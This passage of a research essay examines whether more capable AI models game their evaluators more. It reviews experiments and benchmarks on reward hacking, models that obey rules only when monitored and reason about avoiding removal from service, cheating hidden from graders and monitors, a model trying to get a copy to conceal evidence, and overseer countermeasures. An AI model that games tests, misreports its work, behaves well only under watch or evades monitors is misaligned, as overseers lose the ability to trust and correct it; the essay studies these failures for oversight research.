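The post lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds up transfer between environments linearly, and assumes that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward. A commenter also objected that the model leaves out how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward helps only an agent that already has the local skill, improving that skill further might work better than strengthening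 the reasoning. The same commenter noted that arithmetic transfers widely but has nothing to do with reward, and the same is true of reading instructions carefully. Varied training could therefore strengthen honest skills as much as it strengthens attention to the grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI companies and research organisations, introduces a more general framework. Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that spreading a fixed amount of computing power over more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The framework has been tested on several training pipelines and models, whereas *Physics of RL* offered a hypothesis and a list of experiments that could test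 it.

Developers train models on many kinds of tasks to make them generally capable. If that variety also teaches a model to work out what the grader rewards, the same training that lets an agent handle unfamiliar work would make it more likely to notice when looking good would be rewarded. Capability would then be linked to how systems respond to the incentive to manage overseer trust, as well as to the incentive itself.

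### When the reward is neutral

Cotra argued in 2022 that honesty never scores better in training than behaving well only when it affects the score, and that the two may tie. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when they do. The researchers gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works.

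The researchers then used reinforcement learning in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. A sales agent had to recommend the expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. A coding agent had to leave certain errors in place for users who didn't pay. An assistant had to withhold answers on some scientific topics or send the questions to a weaker model. The reward depended on the quality of the work and on whether the model followed the rule. The researchers monitored every episode they scored, so a model that obeyed only when watched would earn the same reward as one that always obeyed.

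They measured how often the model followed the rule when monitored, and subtracted how often it did so when unmonitored.

| Simulated job | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards | Monitored episodes with strategic reasoning about oversight, before | The same, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 point | 61 points | 2% | 97–99% |
| Sales | 10 points | 95 points | 11% | 99–100% |
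| Assistant | 18 points | 43 points | 26% | 92–99% |

The gaps after training are averages over four runs, and individual runs varied. In one coding run that stopped early, the gap was only 2 points.

The model's reasoning resembled that of a system that wants to stay in use. In one sales episode before reinforcement learning, it recognised that the free plan suited the customer. It then noted that a reviewer was watching and that breaking the rule could get it taken out of service, leaving future customers without its help. Training rewarded compliance, much of which came from such reasoning.

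The company in this experiment would see a model that follows its rules and would have reason to give it more freedom, even though the model ignores those rules when nobody is watching. Customers might prefer the model's unwatched behavior, because it then recommends the cheaper plan. A system can therefore shape one party's trust while serving another party well.

Reinforcement learning alone did not produce the effect. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave a control model the same reinforcement learning without the implanted traits. It showed no difference between watched and unwatched behaviour in two of the three jobs. It showed some difference in the third, but its reasoning was mostly about following the policy, not about oversight. The control had received much less training before the reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the traits' content from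 that of the extra training.

Before reinforcement learning, the control followed the sales rule in 47% of monitored episodes and 12% of unmonitored ones, a larger gap than that of the model with the traits. The gap alone therefore doesn't establish a model's motive, so the researchers used other language models to classify the models' stated motives. They haven't yet compared those classifications with human judgements.

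Once learned, the behaviour carried over to the other two simulated jobs in every combination the researchers tried, with average gaps of 42 to 92 points. It also persisted when the researchers changed how the model found out about the monitoring. But it didn't spread to a different kind of conflict. In an outside test that gives an agent a reason to hide a recommendation that it be replaced, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards.

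The effect reproduced fully in Qwen3.8-27B, partly in the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and not at all in the Nemotron models. The three jobs are close variations on one conflict, and the researchers chose versions in which the model already reasoned strategically. In some runs the gap began to shrink with further training, so longer training might have produced a model that always obeyed. The experiment shows that a reward that is neutral between the two policies can amplify the worse one if the model already leans toward it.

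### How far the lesson spreads

An agent that learns to exploit graders in training might become dishonest in general or only where it expects a grade. A 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues suggested the broader outcome. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it began to give dangerous advice and express admiration for Hitler in conversations unrelated to code.

Anthropic's "Hacker Opus" study, by Qi and colleagues in August 2026, found a narrower effect. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible tasks that rewarded cheating. As Astral Codex Ten describes the results, the model hacked and cheated on dozens of tasks, including a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Yet on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks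 or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. It would help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet only when it expected a visible grader to score its response.

The misbehaviour had therefore spread widely, but mainly among tasks that looked graded. This is reassuring about the model's conduct elsewhere, though the developer still has to predict which tasks the model will treat as graded. An agent working in a company's code repository, where automated tests must pass before anyone accepts its work, is in a setting much like those where it learned to cheat.

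Reinforcement learning can also make a model more honest outside the tasks it trains on. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an OpenAI experiment that added a small share of realistic conversations to ordinary reinforcement learning, designed to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and on detecting deception. However, a model that had learned to recognise what honesty benchmarks reward might also improve on them.

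### From graders to people

The direct evidence that training produces a response concerns graders and monitors. The o3 checkpoints grew more sensitive to an automated grader that scores code, and Hacker Opus misbehaved when it saw a grader. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the grader gained influence relative to parties including users and OpenAI's leadership, whose trust matters after release. A model that writes loops because a grader rewards them, against its users' wishes, is neglecting their trust rather than managing it.

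Extending conclusions about graders to human trust requires a further inference. Little inference is needed when people supply the scores, because the rater is the grader. Williams and colleagues trained small models on simulated users' ratings, and the models learned to tell those users what they wanted to hear. More is needed when automated tests supply the scores and a person reads the result months later. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests how the behaviour might carry over. Training on environments that reward apparent success could teach a model to seek apparent success, and it might then do the same in real use, where its audience is a developer reading a report.

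*Training Natural Schemers* comes closer than the other studies to testing whether a model manages human trust, because its model behaved well for reviewers who could end its deployment. But the researchers gave the model the aims that made deployment valuable to it, so the result can't show how often ordinary training creates such aims.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test the inference more directly. One copy of a model would learn that the people who decide on its release value confident reports while its users need candid ones, and the other would learn the opposite. If the gap in favour of the people who decide on release grew during training, as the grader gap did in o3, the model would be responding to human trust in particular. The test should also vary whether anyone appears to be grading the work. Hacker Opus behaved worse when a grader was visible, so adding a prominent review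 step to keep a similar model honest might bring out the behaviour the review was meant to prevent.

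## Whether more capable models game their evaluators more

If growing capability strengthens the incentive to manage overseers' trust, and training makes systems respond to that incentive, newer models should game their evaluators more than older ones under the same conditions. But developers change the training, the tests and the penalties from one model to the next, so if newer models didn't game their evaluators more, that wouldn't show which step of the argument was wrong.

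Researchers could test the incentive to game evaluators separately from models' inclination to do so. They would tell each model to do one set of tasks honestly, then to win approval on a similar set by any means, with the same budget for each set and the same reviewers judging both. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of an older model's honest work and 70% of its misleading work, and 85% and 90% of a newer model's. The newer model is better at misleading reviewers, but doing so raises its approval rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the older model. If that gain kept shrinking as models became more capable, the argument that the incentive strengthens would be wrong, even if the models became better at deception.

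Most published measurements instead count how often models reward hack, or cheat, on tests. These counts are only a rough guide to how much models try to manage their overseers' trust, since a model that edits a test file may pass the test without fooling the developer.

### Early experiments with flawed scores

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study systematically how reward hacking changes with capability. They trained small reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments, where the agents controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed scores, or proxies, for these environments, each different from a "true" reward that the agent never received.

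In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on how short journeys were, while the proxy reward depended on the average speed of the cars. An agent with a small neural network let its car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. An agent with a larger network stopped its car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then moved faster, which raised the proxy reward, but the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations and the average journey took longer.

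Pan and colleagues varied agents' capability by changing the size of the network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some environments they also changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information. More capable agents often got a higher proxy score and a lower true reward. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy, so testing only the smaller agents would have given little warning of the drop.

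Greater capability did no such harm with the other four proxies. In Riverraid, for example, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the real game. The diabetes result also depends on which of the patient's interests count. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk more but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward measured the expense to a patient with little money.

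These agents had no information about what anyone wanted, and nobody repaired the proxy once an agent had exploited it. The experiments therefore show what can happen when capability grows and the grader stays the same. Pan and colleagues expected hacking to become more pronounced "in the absence of countermeasures", and developers of language models have since introduced many.

### Rising and uneven rates up to mid-2026

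Language models know much more about what people want, but by 2025 some were cheating anyway. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models exploited flaws in the scoring code even though they could tell that users wouldn't want this. The models also disavowed such cheating when asked about it. OpenAI's o3 attempted some form of reward hacking in 1% to 2% of METR's tasks. In one task, it had to speed up a calculation, but it copied the answer from the reference program that the scorer ran first. It described this as a cheating route in a comment in its code.

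*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) attributes such cases partly to more reinforcement learning and partly to greater capability. Many of the cheats would have been too hard for any model before 2024, so cheating should have jumped once models became capable of them, much like the sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' simulations. The post does not establish what happens as models improve beyond that point.

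In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating prevented METR from reliably estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found in its own tests that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

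In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often than less capable ones. AISI gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack, and used another language model to look for violations. Every model cheated sometimes, and The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that how often a model cheats depends heavily on training methods, not just raw capability. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

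More capable models generally cheated more on coding benchmarks that researchers had altered so that only a cheat could pass the tests, according to the US standards agency NIST. Being good at coding doesn't help a model pass these tests honestly, so its only honest option is to fail and explain why. However, weaker models may have tried to cheat and failed, so the result doesn't show that stronger models are more willing to cheat.

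### Falling rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less on several benchmarks. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark with 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the two companies took the top seven places, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had double-digit rates.

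HoneyBench is a set of honeypots that peralice's group, Goodhart Labs, is still developing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all of them in two of the environments. peralice reports that the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about three times as often. A third benchmark, CheatBench, comes from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on it in October 2026, before Fable 5.2 came out. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* puts Opus 5.5's cheating rate at 11% and the next lowest, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%.

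| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Some other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 4.1% | 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| CheatBench | 11% | Not yet released | Muse Spark 1.3 39%, Gemini 75%, Grok 78% |
| HoneyBench | About 30% | About 10% | Above 30% |

Opus 5.5's cheating rate was 4%, 11% or 30% depending on who wrote the tasks, so no single figure describes how often it cheats. Measured progress also varies by benchmark. Fable 5.2 did much better than Opus 5.5 on HoneyBench but no better on Gray Swan's test.

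These results still count against any simple claim that more capable models cheat more. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had seen, and in December a more capable OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The two tests differ, but such a large change in half a year suggests that other factors can affect cheating more than capability does. The gaps between companies also suggest this.

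Low cheating rates can still matter. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, says developers should aim for almost 0% because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that had 20 such chances a day and cheated on each with a probability of 4.1% would cheat at least once on 57% of days.

### Cheaper honest work

The most hopeful explanation for the fall is that stronger models have less need to cheat. In the model of trust, making honest work more productive raises the budget at which shaping becomes worthwhile. Fable 5.2 is better at its work. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz estimates has almost twice its predecessor's chance of success at a given task. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck, and a stronger model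 gets stuck less often.

But a model may cheat on tasks it could do honestly. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the project's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87% to 73%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to do any of the repairs it had looked up, so it could apparently do most of them.

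Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 75% to 54%. The stronger model therefore depended less on shortcuts but still took them when available. Even for a capable system, looking up an answer can take less effort than working it out, so making honest work easier reduces cheating only if it becomes easy enough relative to the shortcut.

### Training against known cheats

Developers may also have trained their models to stop reward hacking. They had strong reasons to, because reward hacking makes a coding agent less useful, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 drew public attention to the problem. Such training would explain why reward hacking rates differ so much between companies whose models have similar abilities.

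Such training may work only in the situations it covers. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

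Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompts", which tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but it is much less likely to go on to lie or commit sabotage. A developer could therefore make a model safer without reducing how often it cheats, or reduce familiar kinds of cheating without making the model more trustworthy elsewhere.

### Gaming that is harder to see

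The explanation that best fits the argument about trust is that models still game their evaluators, but in ways that benchmarks miss. Fable 5.2's false claims about the numbers in its code give this some support. When HoneyBench's automated grader marked those runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. The grader was right, and a reviewer who trusted the model's account would have wrongly overruled it.

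The flawed task that Fable 5.2 exploited came from Terminal-Bench, and peralice had raised its target so that the model couldn't reach it easily. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and it tuned its solution to the test's own examples. If peralice is right that Fable 5.2 still overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, then obvious cheating fell a lot while subtler kinds fell little or not at all. The experiment with one added sentence suggests that part of the improvement may come from the model recognising the trap.

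An earlier model, Fable 5, showed a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) observes that the model's limits seemed to depend more on how detectable a wrong was than on how much harm it did, though Andon Labs calls this interpretation speculative. For example, Fable 5 lied to suppliers about having rival quotes, which suppliers can't easily check. In related simulations, according to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to fix prices, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

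Andon Labs had also found deception in earlier models, but Opus 4.8 behaved better than they did. So misconduct in the simulation fell and then rose again, while capability kept increasing.

Warnings can change how models cheat as well as how often. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and 8.5% with a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the system that ran the test, and four models cheated more after a warning. An evaluator who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement. Kouremetis changed the instructions rather than the training, so the experiment doesn't show that training has the same effect.

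Asking a model whether it cheated does little to help detect cheating. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheat. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors when evasion is the most efficient way to get reward.

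METR drew a similar lesson from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose obvious misbehaviour it found reassuring in one respect, since developers who can see ordinary cheating would probably also notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to hide them. This caution is sensible, especially as OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But measured cheating can't test the argument about trust if both a rise and a fall would support it.

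### A comparison that could decide

Suppose an older model cheats on 30 of 100 tasks and the overseer notices every time, but the overseer notices only 10 cases with its successor. Each of these explanations can produce that fall, so the measured rate isn't enough to tell them apart.

| Model | Good work | Cheating noticed | Failures admitted | Hidden faults | Work approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
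| Older model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Newer model, if honest work became cheaper | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Newer model, if training removed known cheats | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Newer model, if gaming became harder to see | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 90 |

If training removed the cheating and changed nothing else, the newer model would admit failure on tasks where the older one cheated, so the overseer would approve no more work than before. But if honest work becomes easier for the model, or the model hides its gaming better, measured cheating falls from 30% to 10% and approved work rises from 70 tasks to 90. The overseer can't tell these two cases apart when deciding what to approve. If the gaming is better hidden, 20 of the 90 approved tasks have faults that appear only when someone later finds out how the work turned out.

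To look for signs that more capable models game their evaluators more, a company could randomly assign real coding tasks to an older and a newer model and have the same reviewers judge the results without knowing which model did the work. Some months later, other people would record how much of the approved work had failed, for instance because it broke in use, contained a security hole or had to be rewritten. Random assignment matters because people otherwise give newer models harder tasks, which fail more often even when the work is honest. If 5% of one model's approved work failed and 8% of the other's, the researchers would need about 1,000 approved tasks from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

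A rise in later failures wouldn't by itself prove that the newer model had misled anyone, since it might have made honest mistakes that were harder to spot. The researchers would also have to compare its reports with its records, as Yang and colleagues did for coding agents. A report that hid a fault the model had detected would be evidence of shaping trust. If later failures and misleading reports both fell as capability rose, even on work that reviewers find hard to check, that would be strong evidence against the claim that stronger models shape trust more.

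The later checks must also use evidence that never affected training. If a developer rewards models for code that passes a three-month review, future models may learn what that review checks, and passing it will no longer show that the code is good. Tests that the model hasn't seen are a partial substitute, but they may resemble the visible tests too closely. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that such tests added very little to what a language model could detect by judging the code. It studied short programming problems, where a cheat usually shows in the code, whereas a fault in a large system may take months to appear.

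Two further tests would help to separate the explanations. The first would use impossible tasks, where honest skill can't improve a model's results. If a newer model still appeared to cheat less on them, the cause would be training or better concealment. The second would use a kind of loophole that developers haven't trained against, to see whether training had taught the model to avoid cheating in general. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests a more controlled version, which would train a model against only the cheats that a weak evaluator can detect, then use a stronger evaluator to see whether other cheats become rarer or more common.

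## How overseers can respond

A developer who notices that coding agents describe their repairs too favourably can read the next report more sceptically. How much an AI gains from shaping trust therefore depends on what overseers have learned to expect. Overseers can also change what they measure and reward.

### Signal jamming

Suppose every coding agent polishes its reports enough to make its work look three points better than it is. A reviewer who knows this subtracts three points from every report and judges the agents correctly on average. But an agent that submitted an unpolished report would also lose three points and look worse than it is. So all the agents keep polishing, although none gains by it.

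Economists call this signal jamming. The idea comes from Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, in which a manager works hard to look capable to employers. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so the manager has to keep it up or be underestimated.

Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, tested the idea in a laboratory with 84 participants. Each "manager" had a random ability between 0 and 19, which not even the manager knew. Managers chose an effort level in the same range and paid for it themselves. Four "firms" saw only the sum of ability and effort, then bid for the manager. A firm earned the manager's ability minus the wage, so effort didn't benefit the firm and only made the manager look more able. In a control version, firms saw ability separately.

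Managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when their ability was hidden and 4.17 when firms could see it. Effort could gain them nothing when ability was visible, and Koch and colleagues attributed much of the effort in that case to mistakes that managers were slow to correct. When ability was hidden, a point of effort raised wage offers about as much as a point of ability did. Yet the firms' stated estimates of ability were about right on average, so the managers' effort was wasted and did not mislead the typical firm.

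Overseers can correct their beliefs by subtracting a fixed amount from every report, but this does not change k, the return to shaping, because one more unit of shaping still makes an agent look better than its rivals.

### When systems differ in their ability to shape

A fixed correction works only if all agents shape their behaviour by about the same amount. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies agents that differ in two ways. An agent's natural action is what it would do with no reason to impress anyone, and its gaming ability is how easily it can improve on that action. As the rewards for looking good rise, an agent's behaviour becomes more informative about its gaming ability and less informative about its natural action. A good report could then reflect a good repair or the agent's skill at writing reports.

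A small example shows how much information this can destroy. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Suppose the true quality of agents' work has a variance of 1, and random noise in the reports has a variance of 0.25. A rational reviewer starts from the average agent and moves only part of the way towards what a report suggests. If quality, noise and shaping are unrelated, the right fraction is

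weight = variance in quality / total variance in the reports

Without shaping, the weight is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If agents' ability to shape adds a variance of 1, the weight falls to 1/2.25, or 0.44. If it adds a variance of 4, the weight falls to 0.19. In this example the weight also equals the share of the variation in quality that the reports explain, so at 0.19 the reviewer learns little from them.

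Honest systems lose trust they deserve when others shape their reports. Suppose an agent's work is two points better than average. If no one shapes their reports, the reviewer rates the agent 1.6 points above average. If shaping has a variance of 1 and this agent shapes by the average amount, its rating falls to 0.89 points above average. If the others add three points on average and this agent adds none, its report looks one point worse than the typical one, and the reviewer rates the agent 0.44 points below average.

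But a lower weight also makes shaping less rewarding. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that each agent shapes in proportion to its gaming ability multiplied by the weight on the evidence. An agent then shapes half as much when the overseer gives the evidence half the weight. Adding noise of 0.25 to their model, the weight settles where

weight = 1 / (1.25 + variance in ability to shape × weight²)

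| Variance in ability to shape | Weight if agents don't respond to it | Weight once they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The process is therefore partly self-limiting. Reports remain more useful than they would be if agents kept shaping them regardless, though still much less useful than they were without shaping.

This limit exists only if shaping has some disadvantage for the agent besides using up effort. In the earlier model of trust, a reviewer who discounts the whole report lowers v, the visibility of real work, by the same proportion as k, so the agent divides a fixed budget as before. A penalty for shaping changes that division. With k at 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.3 for each unit of shaping, shaping benefited the agent at budgets above 100. If the reviewer's weight drops from 0.80 to 0.44, k drops proportionally, to 0.28. This is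 less than the expected loss, so shaping never benefits the agent as long as the penalty stays the same.

The example also assumes that skill at shaping is unrelated to the quality of the work. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive relationship among students, because the advantages that help them prepare for a test also help them learn. They expect a negative relationship among online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. General capability could make an AI system better at both work and shaping. A good report would then still be evidence that the system is capable, but not that it is honest.

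### Slow overseers and competing ones

An overseer who doesn't notice that agents have begun to shape their reports can judge quality less accurately than one who ignores the reports. Suppose agents' ability to shape reports has a variance of 4 and the reviewer still gives reports the old weight of 0.80. The reviewer's average squared error in judging quality is then 1.84, even after subtracting the average amount of shaping. A reviewer who read no reports and assumed every agent was average would have an error of 1.

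A reviewer who learns from recent experience can also overshoot. Suppose the reviewer sets a new weight based on the last batch of reports, and the agents then adapt to it. The weight goes from 0.80 to 0.26, then to 0.66, 0.34 and 0.59, and gradually settles near 0.47. Heavy reliance encourages shaping, which makes the reports unreliable. The reviewer then relies on them less, the agents shape less, and the reports look trustworthy again.

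People learn when they get quick feedback. In the laboratory market, 77% of the offers that managers accepted in the first six rounds lost the firm money, but only 36% did in the last six. Those firms found out the manager's true ability at the end of each round, whereas a developer may not discover a hidden fault for months. By then, a new model that behaves differently may have replaced the one that caused it.

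Frankel and Kartik find that an overseer can do better by committing in advance to put less weight on the evidence than seems justified. In the example with a variance of 1, the weight settles at 0.61 without such a commitment, but the best weight to commit to is 0.54. Setting the weight slightly below 0.61 does almost no harm in itself, and it makes the reports more accurate because agents have less incentive to shape them. The average squared error falls only from 0.39 to 0.37 in this example.

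Competition makes such restraint difficult. A bank that ignores part of what a credit score reveals will lose out to banks that use all of it, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to give the score the higher weight. A company that waits for better evidence before giving an agent more freedom may likewise lose business to one that acts on the agent's reports.

Competition also favours the overseers who are easiest to impress. In the laboratory, managers took the highest offer about 97% of the time, and the wages they accepted exceeded their average ability. The firms' beliefs were accurate on average, but the most optimistic firms hired the managers and often lost money. If companies compete to deploy AI agents, those that overrate the agents most may give them the most freedom.

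Frankel and Kartik show that letting more observers see an agent's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. A test that one developer uses privately may therefore become less informative to that developer once customers also use its results to choose products.

### Help from AI in checking

Besides discounting evidence that systems have shaped, overseers can collect evidence that is harder to shape. AI checkers can read more of a system's work than a person can, which raises v, and catch more of its shortcuts, which raises p, the chance of discovery. In the earlier model, raising p from 1% to 2% was enough to remove the incentive to shape evidence.

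The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's automated check stopped dangerous commands far more often than human testers did, but the overseers in Engels and colleagues' games did badly against much stronger systems.

An AI checker also has incentives of its own. Redwood Research considers what happens when one copy of a model monitors another. A monitor that seeks reward on its own episode gains nothing by protecting the other copy, so it has a reason to report misbehaviour. But developers won't reward a report they can't confirm, so that reason lasts only while they can recognise the misbehaviour once it is pointed out. A monitor that wants to stay in use might keep quiet, since exposing a copy of itself could lead developers to withdraw both. The monitored copy might also persuade or trick the monitor. These are arguments about idealised systems, not experimental findings.

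Developers can avoid the shared interest by using a different model as the checker, but they may have to rely on a weaker one. They also have to pay for the checking and investigate false alarms.

### Scoring by later outcomes

A developer could wait three months and score a repair by whether it still works. This raises v, because the score depends more on the work and less on how the agent described it. It also raises p for faults that a reviewer would miss on the day of the repair.

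The laboratory market gives some indirect support. When firms could see managers' ability before making an offer, managers chose zero effort 40% of the time, compared with 17% when firms couldn't. Wen and colleagues' models also misled people less when training rewarded correct answers.

But outcomes are often noisy. A good repair may fail because somebody else changed the program, and a bad one may survive because nobody used it. Suppose an agent can't influence the outcome, but luck adds a variance of 1. The right weight on the outcome is then 0.50. This makes outcomes better evidence than reports when agents vary widely in their ability to shape reports (0.47), but worse when they vary less (0.61). An overseer does best by using both reports and outcomes.

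Waiting also slows training, which needs many scores, and three months is a long time for a developer who releases several models a year. Meanwhile, users have to deal with the faults. A late score can also reward everything the agent did before it arrived, including steps that only made the outcome look better. For example, an agent that handles both bug reports and repairs could learn to close reports without fixing the bugs.

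### Rewarding single steps

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to stop training from rewarding such sequences of steps. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training improves each step using only the reward for that step, so the system doesn't learn to prepare for later rewards. The overseer looks ahead instead. The reward is

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

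where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns one point if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. In ordinary training, the final point also rewards the agent for how it wrote the tests, so training favours trivial tests, which earn an average of 1 point rather than 0.6. With the method in *MONA*, a reviewer scores the tests when the agent writes them. If the reviewer gives the thorough tests 0.8 and the trivial ones 0.3, training favours thorough tests, whether or not the program later passes.

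The method therefore rewards the agent for each step without counting later steps. In the repeated calculation, this is equivalent to setting the discount factor d to zero between steps. The agent then has no reason to give up approval now to manipulate a later score. It also gains nothing by protecting its reputation for later steps, so the overseer must catch a shortcut in the step where it occurs.

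*MONA* still allows reward hacking within a single step, which it accepts as the easier problem. If the agent could describe its trivial tests so persuasively that the reviewer gave them 0.9, training would favour them again. The method depends on the overseer's approval, so k still matters, and it may matter more than before for shaping trust.

The overseer's foresight also limits what the system can learn, because an agent gains nothing from a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't see. This makes the system safer if the strategy is manipulative, but it can also keep the system from learning a better, unfamiliar way to test a program.

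Redwood Research suggests a way to recover some of that performance. A developer could train a system to care only about the return on its current action, then remove the approval term for tasks in deployment. The system's best action would then be the one that most helps to earn the final reward, but the system would still have little reason to plan beyond a single action. The proposal assumes that training produces a system with such narrow aims. The method favours that outcome, but it could also produce a mixture of other habits.

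### Keeping some assessments out of training

A developer who trains a model on every available assessment has no independent way to find out what the model learned. Redwood Research recommends holding out some high-quality oversight signals, using them to judge a model but never to train it. For example, expert reviewers might examine a sample of repairs in depth while training relies on cheaper automated tests. If the model does well on the tests but the experts rate its repairs poorly, it has probably learned to hack the tests.

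Keeping a signal out of training preserves p, because training can't teach a model to get past a check that never affects its reward. But the developer's best evidence then doesn't directly improve the model. Expert review is also expensive, and staff may want to train on every result they have paid for.

Even a held-out check loses value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a trustworthy model, and the check passes all of those but also misses 10% of the untrustworthy ones. Then 29% of the models that pass are untrustworthy. If only 5% of runs produce a trustworthy model, 66% of those that pass are untrustworthy. This happens even though no model was trained against the check, because the developer is selecting for models that it misses. Redwood Research similarly warns that keeping evaluations out of training isn't enough, because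 other changes to training could make a model better at gaming evaluations or at avoiding notice. Developers also need to understand why a change improved the results.

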